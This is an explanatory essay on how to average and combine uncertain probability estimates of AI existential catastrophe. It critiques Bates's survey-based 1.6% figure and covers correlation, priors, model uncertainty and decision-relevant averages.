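| At first, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
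| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six figures | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the overall question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

All the averages in the table are geometric means of odds. The fifth question accounts for a little over half of the difference between experts and others, though Bates thought it accounted for almost all of it. Putting the experts' 75.9% for that question into the first column raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with 29.6% for the experts.

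The third question also affects what "low-risk world" means in the essay. A respondent who thought that somebody would almost certainly order an AGI to attack humanity would give a very low answer, which would make the product very low too. Such a world counts as low-risk only because the AI is not out of control, and Bates acknowledges that most of humanity might die in it.

He adopted the method of synthetic estimates unchanged. For each of the six questions, he took the answer of a randomly chosen respondent, and he multiplied the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. If all 42 people answered every question, there would be about 5.5 billion possible combinations, and only 42 of them would consist of one person's answers. Picking each answer separately makes the draws independent, whether or not the respondents' own answers were. (Multiplying each person's own six answers gives products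 that average 17.3%.)

About half of the 5,000 synthetic estimates were below 3%, so the median was close to 3%. Bates put about 38% of the estimates in the lowest category of risk and another 13% or so between that category and 3%, though a reader of his chart put the share below 1% at 33%. 7.6% were above 35%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%, but Bates used the geometric mean of odds for his headline figure of 1.6%.

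The version of the essay that later won a prize calls this figure only a "geometric mean", which readers could take as an average of the probabilities themselves. When a reader asked, Bates explained that he had always averaged odds, and he corrected the forum version. He had also used an approximation, because his computer could not take the 5,000th root of the product of 5,000 small numbers. With typical odds of 0.016, that product would be around 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, too small for ordinary software to store. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids the problem.

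### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Bates describes 18.7% as a naive estimate that ignores uncertainty, and 1.6% as the estimate after including it. But he calculated the first by averaging the answers to each of the six questions and multiplying the averages, and the second by multiplying sampled answers and then averaging the products. The order makes no difference with arithmetic means and independent draws, but it can make a large difference with geometric means of odds.

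Suppose an argument has three premises, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 90%, independently of the others. The corresponding odds are 1/4 and 9. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. Multiplying the 60% averages for the three premises gives 21.6%.

If we multiply first instead, the eight equally likely combinations give one product of 0.8%, three of 3.6%, three of 16.2% and one of 72.9%. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives about 8.9%. The premises are the same in both calculations, but the "risk" falls from 21.6% to 8.9%. The expected probability is 16.6% whether we multiply the averages (55% × 55% × 55%) or average the eight products.

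The geometric mean of odds gives extra influence to values near 0% and 100%, so it overshoots at one stage and undershoots at the other. In Bates's example, answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99% have an arithmetic mean of 83% but a geometric mean of odds of 99%. Most answers to his survey questions were above 50%, and some were very close to 100%, so their geometric mean of odds was high. The products of six answers were mostly far below 50%, and some were tiny, so their geometric mean of odds was low.

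A like-for-like comparison uses one kind of average for both stages.

| | Average each question, then multiply | Multiply, then average the products |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |

The 9.74% comes from an exchange after publication. A reader predicted that the average of the synthetic estimates should converge on the product of the arithmetic means for the six questions, and asked Bates to calculate that product. He got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. Bates attributed the difference to missing survey answers, but chance is enough to explain it. The spread of his results implies a standard deviation of at least 11 percentage points, so the average of 5,000 runs would typically be off by at least 0.15 points, which is more than the actual gap of 0.09.

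Including the uncertainty therefore did not change the expected probability. Combining the survey's answers as if they were independent gives a mean risk of a little under 10%, so 18.7% was too high an estimate and 1.6% was much too low.

Sandberg and colleagues got 21.45% by taking the arithmetic mean, over all the draws, of the probability that the galaxy is empty. In a draw with a given N, this probability is e⁻ᴺ, and its logarithm is −N. These logarithms average −100, so the geometric mean of the probabilities is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, the same figure that created the paradox. Using odds instead of probabilities still gives less than 10⁻⁴³, so the Fermi paradox dissolves only if one takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

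Bates explained the fall differently. He argued that a high draw cannot cancel a low one, and that people who multiply single best estimates miss this. For example, four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100%, the highest possible, would not raise it.

That is true within a single run, but the runs in which all the draws are high offset it in the average, as in the four-premise example. Low draws make many of the synthetic estimates small without reducing their average below the product of the means.

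### What the high estimates imply

The figures in the essay are enough to rule out 1.6% as the expected probability, even without the arithmetic mean. If 7.6% of the weight is on worlds with a risk above 35%, then these worlds alone contribute at least

7.6% × 35% = 2.66%

to the probability of catastrophe.

The other shares that Bates gives can tighten the bound. About 5% of the weight is on risks of 50% or more, which contributes at least 2.5 percentage points. Another 2.6% is on risks between 35% and 50%, which contributes at least 0.9 points. About 41% is on risks between 3% and 35%, which contributes at least 1.2 points. The total is about 4.6%, with the low-risk half of the distribution still counted as zero.

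Someone who accepts this distribution can consistently say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but not that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. Bates himself wrote that some worlds must be "absolutely terrifying" to balance the many low-risk ones, and that this was one reason the simple mean was so much higher than his headline figure.

### Checks on the result

Bates tested his model by repeating the calculation with only the self-described experts, and again with the probabilities from Carlsmith and his reviewers after multiplying their odds by 1.5 and assuming that AGI exists. He chose 1.5 because it reproduced the Future Fund's overall estimate, and said it had no theoretical basis. In both cases, about 35% to 40% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis, and the simple mean stayed roughly in line with the fund's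 estimate. He also ran the unadjusted figures from Carlsmith and the reviewers, and low risks again outnumbered high ones.

As another check, Bates varied each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by no more than 1%. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's product. Bates took this as evidence that his method does not itself produce low risk estimates, and that the main result came from real uncertainty. The test shows that the code multiplies correctly. But when the inputs hardly vary, the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are nearly equal, so the test cannot show which of them is the probability of catastrophe when the inputs vary a lot.

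Bates then shortened the model from six steps to four by merging steps that might not be separate. For instance, the permanent loss of human power and an existential catastrophe may be too closely linked to draw independently. The shorter model produced fewer extremely low risks, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed, which answers the worry that he had merely chosen too many steps. All of these checks concern the shape of the distribution, and they support his claim that whenever people disagree widely about several steps, many of the products will be small.

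A reader pointed out that a few extreme answers might be driving the result, and that some respondents might not have thought much about the subject or might not be comfortable giving probabilities. In response, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenths of the answers to each question and ran the model again. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low risks were still common, but the very lowest were much rarer. He called this an important limitation that he had completely overlooked.

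A few very low answers can substantially lower the headline figure. Suppose one of the 42 respondents changes an answer from 1% to 0.01%. That answer enters one synthetic estimate in 42 on average, and the change divides each estimate it enters by 100. The geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of about 100 to the power of 1/42, or roughly 10%, while the arithmetic mean of the answers to that question falls by 0.02 percentage points. At the high end, a change from 99% to 99.99% multiplies an estimate by 1.01. Removing equal numbers of high and low answers therefore changes the headline figure, because the low answers had far more effect on it.

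The method also spreads extreme answers across more of the estimates. If each person's answers stay together, somebody who gives extremely low answers to three questions affects only one product in 42. Picking each answer separately puts at least one of those three answers in about 7% of the synthetic estimates.

From the start, Bates had changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%, because 100% can't be converted to odds and a single 0% would make the whole geometric mean zero. He left all other answers alone. As he admitted, this meant that a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Similarly, an answer of 0.1% pulled the result down further than an answer of 0%.

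### What Bates claimed, and the prize

Bates says the essay's whole point is that "means are misleading", and that he does not want to put too much emphasis on the headline figure of 1.6%. His preferred result is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He acknowledges that the arithmetic mean and the median are both higher than 1.6%. In discussion, he described his preference for the geometric mean of odds as weak and accepted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. He also withdrew a footnote in which he had tried to connect the two averages to different kinds of bet.

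He did not consider 1.6% a negligible risk either. If a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of death, he would have to think very hard about it.

Bates's claim about the distribution is much better supported than the 1.6%. Given the survey answers and independent draws, about half of the synthetic estimates are below 3%, but this may not be evidence about the actual world. Bates thought the weakest part of his argument was the assumption that a survey of people interested in AI risk gives a reliable distribution over the risk itself. He also warned that his method was "incredibly brittle" if the answers to different questions were correlated, and that he had only one model of the steps to catastrophe.

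But some of Bates's conclusions are about the probability of catastrophe, not the shape of a distribution. He writes that people who work on AI risk systematically overestimate it, and that the actual risk is almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts think. These claims depend on the 1.6% figure. The survey's arithmetic mean, 9.65%, is about two-thirds of the Future Fund's 15%, which is far from an order of magnitude lower. His concluding section gives the simple average of the risks as "perhaps around 15%", which is higher than the mean he had calculated.

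In September 2023, the essay won one of two third prizes, worth $25,000, in a contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had launched that March. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning entries, and that they had sometimes liked an entry for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, but he did not name those entries.

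## What does change the expected probability

Bates's synthetic estimates average just under 10% because he drew the answers to his six questions independently and assumed that those six steps describe how a catastrophe would happen. If either assumption is wrong, the expected probability changes, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. It also changes if the numbers in the product were not means.

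### Premises that move together

When the uncertainties about two premises are not independent, the mean of the product has an extra term:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). It is positive if the two probabilities tend to be above their means in the same worlds, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. If the uncertainties are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means.

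Suppose two premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each probability is always 40 percentage points from its mean of 50%, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so their covariance can be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.16.

| How the premises are related | Possible risks | Covariance | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low or both high | 1% or 81% | +0.16 | 41% |
| Independent | 1%, 9% or 81% | 0 | 25% |
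| One low whenever the other is high | 9% | −0.16 | 9% |

Each premise, taken alone, has the same distribution in every row. When the premises are opposed, each is still uncertain, but the risk is exactly 9% in both worlds.

The proportional effect of correlation grows with the number of premises. If each premise is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the mean product for four premises is 6.25% when they vary independently and 32.8% when all four are low or high together. With six premises, the two figures are 1.56% and 26.6%.

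Premises about AI could be positively or negatively correlated. Carlsmith says that if AI capabilities grow very fast, people will have less time to learn from failures, and misaligned systems may have a larger advantage over their competitors. Both large-scale damage and a permanent loss of human power are then more likely. But he also thinks that frightening failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. If so, people may respond in time in the worlds with the most alarming failures, and a high probability for his fourth premise would go with a lower one for his fifth.

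### Aida and Bjorn

A reader of Bates's essay illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% to each of six steps, so her probability of catastrophe is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% to each step, so his is about 94%. If we trust them equally, the overall probability depends heavily on how we combine their estimates.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average their two final probabilities | 47% |
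| Pick Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random for each step, multiply, and average the products | 2.6% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds of their two final probabilities | 0.4% |

The expected probability is 47% if one forecaster is correct about all six steps and we can't tell which. It is 2.6% if a separate coin toss decides who is correct about each step. There are then 64 equally likely combinations, and in 50 of them each forecaster is right about at least two steps. Bjorn is right about every step in only one combination, so his view gets a weight of 1/64 instead of the one-half we meant to give it. The expected probability is not 0.4% under either assumption.

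The choice between 47% and 2.6% therefore depends on why the forecasters disagree. Perhaps Bjorn thinks that people can't control anything much more capable than themselves, and this belief raises all six of his answers. Or perhaps each of his answers rests on its own evidence, and they are all high by chance. The reader who invented the example thought that real researchers differ in how optimistic they are in general, but did not think this justified going all the way to the simple average.

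Another reader suggested a way to check Bates's survey for the same problem. If respondents' answers to different questions were unrelated, multiplying each person's own six answers should give about the same average as multiplying answers from six randomly chosen people. But the respondents' own products average 17.3%, while the synthetic estimates, which mix answers from different people, average 9.65%. Mixing the answers lowered the mean by about 44% and moved it from above the Future Fund's 15% to below it.

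Bates did not think this invalidated an argument about orders of magnitude. The geometric mean of odds for the respondents' own products was 2.3%, close to his 1.6%. He had also calculated the correlations between pairs of questions and found more positive ones than he would have expected by chance. But these mostly involved the alignment question, so he judged independence a reasonable assumption.

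Weak correlations can add up, however, because six questions make 15 pairs. If every question had a mean answer of 70% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a correlation of 0.2 between two answers would raise the mean of their product by 0.2 × (0.3/0.7)², or about 3.7%. Fifteen such pairs would raise the mean of the product of all six answers by about 55%, before counting effects that involve three or more questions.

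The 17.3% is also uncertain. A single respondent whose answers are all close to 100% can add as much as 2.4 points to the average of 42 products, so a handful of people could account for the whole gap. How to treat the correlation between answers depends on its cause. The analyst should keep each person's answers together if alignment and containment are hard for the same reasons, but scrambling the answers removes an error if some people are just pessimistic about everything.

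### What a coherent person has already included

Carlsmith was right not to add a covariance term to his product of 5.1%, provided that he conditioned each probability properly on the earlier premises.

Suppose someone starts out with equal confidence in Aida and Bjorn, and thinks that one of them is right about everything. Their credence in the first step is the average of 10% and 99%, which is 54.5%. If the first step comes true, the weight on Bjorn rises by Bayes' rule to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or 90.8%, because he expected the step and Aida did not. Each further step that comes true raises it again.

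| Step | Weight on Bjorn if all earlier steps came true | Credence in this step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 47.6% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 47.1% |

The product of the six credences is 47.1%, the same as the average of the two final probabilities. In general, if the probabilities of two successive premises in each world are X and Y, a coherent person's credence in the second premise, given the first, is

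P(B | A) = E[XY] / E[X].

Multiplying the credence in the second premise given the first by E[X], the credence in the first, gives E[XY], so no further correction for correlation is needed. In the example where the two premises are both at 10% or both at 90%, the credence in the second rises from 50% to 82% if the first is true, and 50% × 82% = 41%.

The 2.6% comes from using 54.5% for all six steps, which ignores that five correct predictions by Bjorn are a reason to believe his sixth. Carlsmith worries about this mistake when he says that people may fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises. The remedy is to reconsider the later probabilities. If they already account for the dependence between steps, adding a covariance term would count it twice. If an analyst draws each premise's probability independently from a distribution whose mean is a properly conditioned credence, the simulation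 gives the right expected probability, though probably the wrong spread.

### Best guesses that are not means

People often give the value they think most likely, which statisticians call the mode. Imagine a premise whose probability is most likely 95%, but has a 20% chance of being only 10%, perhaps because a theory that supports it could be wrong. The mean is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%.

For a chain of six such premises, multiplying the most likely values gives 73.5%, but multiplying the means gives only 22.5%. A simulation with independent draws would also average 22.5%. The weight on low values does reduce the answer here, and an analyst who had multiplied the most likely values should accept the lower figure. However, the simulation corrects the inputs, and the analyst could have made the same correction without it by raising the mean, 78%, to the sixth power.

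The correction can also raise the estimate. If a premise has an 80% chance of having a probability of 5% and a 20% chance of having a probability of 90%, the mean is 22%, well above the most likely value of 5%. An analyst who thinks a probability lies between 1% and 100% might choose 10% as the middle, since it is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. If the logarithm of the probability is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the mean is about 21.5%. A spread that is symmetric around the chosen value needs no correction, because that value is the mean.

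Bates's survey asked for single numbers, but some respondents told him that their real views had two peaks, which a single number could not express. Anyone who reported the peak at the higher probability gave an answer above their mean, and anyone who reported the other peak gave one below it. The survey's mean of 17.3% or 9.65% could therefore be too high or too low, even as a summary of what the respondents thought.

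### Noisy estimates and priors

An estimate can also differ from the mean because it leaves out what the analyst knew beforehand. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that donors make this mistake when they multiply several rough guesses and treat the result as a charity's expected value. Even if the errors average to zero, the highest estimates are likely to be too high, because some are high only by mistake.

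The same thing happens with reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, deals with this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. If we treat the restaurants the same way, the one with three reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, and the one with 200 scores 4.70.

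The site's average serves as a prior, a view held before seeing the particular evidence. GiveWell uses a more general formula, which assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate have normal distributions (bell curves). With a prior mean m₀ and variance s₀², and an estimate e whose error has variance s², the adjusted mean is

(m₀/s₀² + e/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²).

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. The adjusted mean is 5 if the error also has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.1 if the error has a standard deviation of 10. Uncertainty about the estimate therefore changes the expected value even though the error is as likely to be positive as negative.

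Applying this to a probability is easier in log-odds, which can take any value. Suppose someone's prior for AI catastrophe is centred on 1%, and a new argument points to 20%. If the prior and the argument are equally uncertain, the adjusted distribution is centred on about 4.8%. If the argument's error has half the standard deviation of the prior, the centre is 11.6%, and if it has twice the standard deviation, the centre is 1.9%. These are medians, and the expected probabilities are somewhat higher. For example, if both standard deviations are 1 in log-odds, the expected probability is about 5.9%, compared with the median of 4.8%.

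The same adjustment raises the estimate from a noisy argument for a very low risk. If the argument had pointed to 0.01%, equal uncertainty would put the centre at about 0.1%, ten times as high. The formula lowers estimates above the prior and raises those below it, so it does not support a general rule that uncertain estimates of AI risk should fall.

The expected probability also depends on whether the analyst adjusts the total or the separate steps, because a prior that seems modest for one step can change the total a lot when applied to every step. Lowering six estimates from 90% to 80% cuts their product from 53% to 26%. Raising six estimates from 20% to 35% increases their product almost 30-fold, from 0.006% to 0.18%.

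Choosing the prior is the hardest part. GiveWell notes that BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten average reviews rather than one or 100, and believes that the rankings changed dramatically when the site altered the number. For a charity that treats children for worms, the prior could come from similar charities, all health charities or charitable spending in general, and nobody has the averages for any of these. The choice is at least as hard for AI. Past predictions of human extinction suggest a very low prior, while the fate of species that met more capable competitors suggests a higher one.

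An analyst also has to check whether an estimate already includes the prior. Carlsmith had two general doubts about his argument. It felt to him like a very specific story about the future, of a kind that usually turns out to be wrong, and the people he discussed it with most were far more worried about AI than average. He tried "hazily" to allow for these doubts in his six probabilities. Lowering his 5.1% towards a low prior for the same reasons would count those doubts twice.

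Once all such adjustments are made, the result is an ordinary credence. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes this approach and objects that it treats two equal probabilities the same way even if one rests on shaky reasoning and the other on solid reasoning, when people should hesitate more before acting on the shaky one. This objection concerns how people use the probability in decisions, and accepting it does not require changing the number.

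### The chance that the argument is wrong

The distributions so far describe uncertainty within an argument. The argument itself may also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call the catastrophe X and let A mean that the argument for a risk estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A scientific report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, which the report's calculation left out.

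A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. In a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can come from the background theory, from the model that applies it to the case, or from the calculations. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb.

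Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from an American accelerator at less than two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The accelerator had been running for five years when other researchers found a gap in the argument. The analysis had used the survival of the Earth and other bodies, despite constant natural collisions, as evidence of safety. But observers would find their planet had survived even in a universe where most planets did not.

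*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same objection to a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With any realistic chance of error, such a figure adds almost nothing to the total, and the risk depends almost entirely on how likely a mistake is and what would happen if there were one.

The correction raises extremely low estimates because almost any alternative is higher. Extremely high estimates fall for the same reason. Ord and colleagues say that it hardly matters for moderate ones, and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the chance of a flaw is tiny, but an argument about an unprecedented technology is much less reliable than a typical piece of physics. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six premises are a poor guide, and the risk in that case is 15%, the overall probability is

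0.7 × 5.1% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%.

If the risk in that case is only 1%, the overall probability is 3.9%. Doubting the argument can raise or lower the overall probability, depending on how likely a person would think catastrophe is without it.

### Other routes and other models

Even a sound chain of premises leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. Carlsmith mentions systems built out of curiosity, and dangerous systems that did not look attractive to use but were deployed by accident. If there is a 5.1% chance that all six premises are true, and a 2% chance of catastrophe when at least one is false, the other routes add 94.9% × 2%, or 1.9 percentage points. This is close to the top of the one or two points that Carlsmith would have added.

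Several readers thought that Bates had made a larger mistake by relying on a conjunctive model, in which many things must all go wrong to cause a catastrophe. The argument can also be written so that many things must all go right to prevent one. People who dislike giving high probabilities will reach opposite conclusions depending on which version they use. If they give each of six steps a probability of 80%, the risk is 26% when all six are needed for catastrophe, but 74% when all six are needed for safety.

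Reversing the model reverses the apparent lesson of the simulation. If six independent safeguards must all work for humanity to survive, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or 90% chance of working, about 89% of the simulated worlds have less than a 1% chance of survival. An analyst could conclude from that distribution that humanity is probably doomed. The products cluster near zero in both models, but here they are probabilities of survival rather than catastrophe.

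Bates replied that a good model multiplies probabilities when several things must happen together and adds them when there are separate routes, and that critics with a different model should publish it. His own search had found no other quantitative model, but catastrophe could still come by a route that no one has published. Someone who is unsure which model is right should take a weighted average of their results. With equal weights on the two models at 80% per step, the expected probability is 50%. One reader who proposed this kind of averaging was not very keen on it, but thought it would at least reflect the disagreement about models and partly average out their biases.

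Changing the structure can also lower the estimated risk. In a follow-up essay, Bates pointed out that Carlsmith's steps leave out timing. If researchers solve alignment before a misaligned system takes over, the catastrophe never happens. He therefore built a model in which the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war comes first.

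Bates had asked survey respondents when they expected a catastrophe and when they expected alignment to be solved. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe, depending on how he asked, and 2060 for alignment. Using only the medians, alignment would always be solved a few years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected it to be solved before a catastrophe. When Bates ran the simulation thousands of times with dates drawn at random from the survey, the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

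Bates held the probability of each step fixed at its mean in these runs, so the fall came from uncertainty about the order of events, not from low draws. Suppose catastrophe would come in either 2040 or 2070, and a solution to alignment in either 2050 or 2080, with equal and independent chances. On average, the solution comes ten years too late. But in one of the four combinations, it comes in 2050, twenty years before the catastrophe, and prevents it. As with the empty galaxy, using average inputs gives the wrong answer because the outcome is not a linear function of them.

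The size of the reduction is much less certain than the mechanism. Some of the probability taken from AI catastrophe went to nuclear war and other disasters, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than a third. Bates also assumed that solving alignment is a single event that removes the risk completely, and he thought experts could improve on that assumption. In his model, moving AI's arrival from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halves the risk by giving researchers more time.

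### One unknown rate over many periods

Uncertainty can also lower the total risk when humanity faces the same unknown danger again and again. Suppose the risk of catastrophe per century is either 0% or 20%, with equal weight on each, and doesn't change over time. The expected probability for the next century is 10%, exactly as it would be if the risk were known to be 10%. Over ten centuries, however, the chance of survival is

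0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 55%,

whereas at a constant 10% it would be only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

The difference again comes from covariance, because every century shares the same unknown rate, as every period did in the earlier model of patients.

Bayes' rule gives the same result when applied one century at a time. Each century without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the true risk is zero, so the expected risk for the next century falls.

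| Century | Expected risk if humanity has survived so far | Chance of surviving to its end | The same chance at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 8.9% | 82% | 81% |
| Fifth | 5.8% | 66% | 59% |
| Tenth | 2.4% | 55% | 35% |

After 100 centuries, the chance of survival is still about 50% with the unknown rate, but less than one in 30,000 at a constant 10%. The flaw in the accelerator analysis is a reason to be careful about treating humanity's past survival as evidence of safety, but it does not affect the survival chances in the table, which can be calculated today from the two possible rates.

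The same calculation could apply to a series of AI systems. Bates acknowledged that his six-step model considers only one AGI, although containing the first might not mean that people could contain the next. Suppose people build ten systems, and each is equally likely to have no chance or a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all ten share the same unknown chance, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 45%. If each system's chance is independent of the others', the risk is about 65%. Both figures are far above the 10% risk from a single system.

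## Which single number should guide a decision

Someone may have to use an analyst's distribution over the risk to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Summarizing that distribution by its mean, its median or its geometric mean of odds can lead to opposite decisions.

### A measure that halves the risk

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 23.5%. The mean is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 23.5% = 10%. The median is 1%, because that value has more than half of the probability, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.8%. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, in whatever unit the decision maker uses to compare outcomes. A safety measure would halve the risk, whether it is 1% or 23.5%, at a loss of 4 units.

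Without the measure, the expected loss is 10% × 100 = 10 units. With it, the expected loss is 4 + 5% × 100 = 9 units, so paying is better by 1 unit. Someone who relied on the median would expect the measure to save only 0.5 units, and someone who relied on the geometric mean of odds would expect 1.9. Both would refuse to pay 4 and would be 1 unit worse off on average.

| | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Gain from paying |
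|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk world (60%) | 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| High-risk world (40%) | 23.5 | 15.75 | +7.75 |
| Average | 10 | 9 | +1 |

Anyone who pays for the measure is probably in the low-risk world, where it costs more than it is worth. But the net gain in the high-risk world is more than twice the net loss in the low-risk one. On 1,000 planets in this position, we would expect 6 catastrophes on the 600 low-risk planets and 94 on the 400 high-risk ones. Using the measure on all 1,000 costs 4,000 units and prevents 50 catastrophes, which is worth 5,000 units.

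In general, let L be the loss from a catastrophe, c the cost of the measure, and k the fraction of the risk that remains afterwards. If these are the same in every world, then

expected loss without the measure = L × E[R],
expected loss with the measure = c + k × L × E[R].

The measure is worth its cost if E[R] is greater than c / ((1 − k)L), which is 4/50 = 8% in the example. Both formulas use only the mean of the distribution, because the expected loss is linear in the risk. The measure would save the same 1 unit if the risk were known to be exactly 10%, or if catastrophe were certain in one world out of ten and impossible in the others.

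Bates objected in discussion that acting on the mean throws away information about the distribution, and compared it to stocking trousers with 1.97 legs. The shop can stock trousers with two legs instead, but the decision maker here can only pay or not pay, and has to make the same choice in both worlds because nobody can tell which one is actual. The rest of the distribution would matter if the decision maker could find out which world is actual before choosing, if the measure worked better in one world than in the other, or if the decision maker disliked unknown risks more than known ones.

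### A bet on two coins

A reader of Bates's essay suggested a bet that illustrates the same point. One coin is fair. The other is biased and lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise.

The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. The bet is therefore worth

0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

on average. The geometric mean of odds is about 9%, and at that probability the bet would seem to lose about $11. The median gives no clear advice, since any number between 1% and 49% has half of the weight on either side. Unlike a decision about AI, this bet is easy to repeat. Over 1,000 rounds, with a new biased coin each time, a player should expect to win about 250 times and finish about $5,000 ahead.

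Someone who priced bets by the geometric mean of odds could lose money for certain. The biased coin's chance of landing heads is either 2% or 98%. The geometric mean of those odds gives 50%, so this person would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads. The biased coin can land heads with either heads or tails on the fair coin, and each combination has a probability of 1% or 49%. The geometric mean of those odds gives about 9%, so they would sell a $100 ticket on each combination for about $9. Together, the two tickets they sold pay out exactly when the one they bought does, so they lose about $32 however the coins land.

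Suppose they buy that ticket and sell the other two for $9 each, which leaves them $32 down. If the biased coin lands tails, none of the tickets pays. If it lands heads, they collect $100 on the ticket they bought and owe $100 on one of the tickets they sold. They lose $32 either way. With means, the three probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%, so the first two add up to the third. An analyst who adds the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe needs an average that preserves such sums.

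### What each average is best at predicting

Forecasting contests often use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, again coded as 1 or 0. A forecaster who reports r therefore gets a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If the risk in each world is R and its mean is m, the expected penalty is

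E[R(1 − r)² + (1 − R)r²] = m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r² = (r − m)² + m(1 − m).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when r = m, so the best report is the mean.

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. The expected penalty is

−m ln r − (1 − m) ln(1 − r).

Its slope is −m/r + (1 − m)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = m. The slope is negative when r is below m and positive when r is above m, so the mean is again the best forecast.

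The table gives the expected penalties for four possible reports in the example with the safety measure, where lower is better.

| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (median) | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 3.8% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.094 | 0.362 |
| 10% (mean) | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 23.5% (highest possible risk) | 0.108 | 0.386 |

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the logarithmic score punishes underestimates of rare events so severely that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. The last row shows that this would be a mistake. In a footnote, they say more exactly that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. They add that the median might be closer to what we intuitively mean by someone's "true belief". That may be what people have in mind, but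 reporting a median of 1% would still score badly here.

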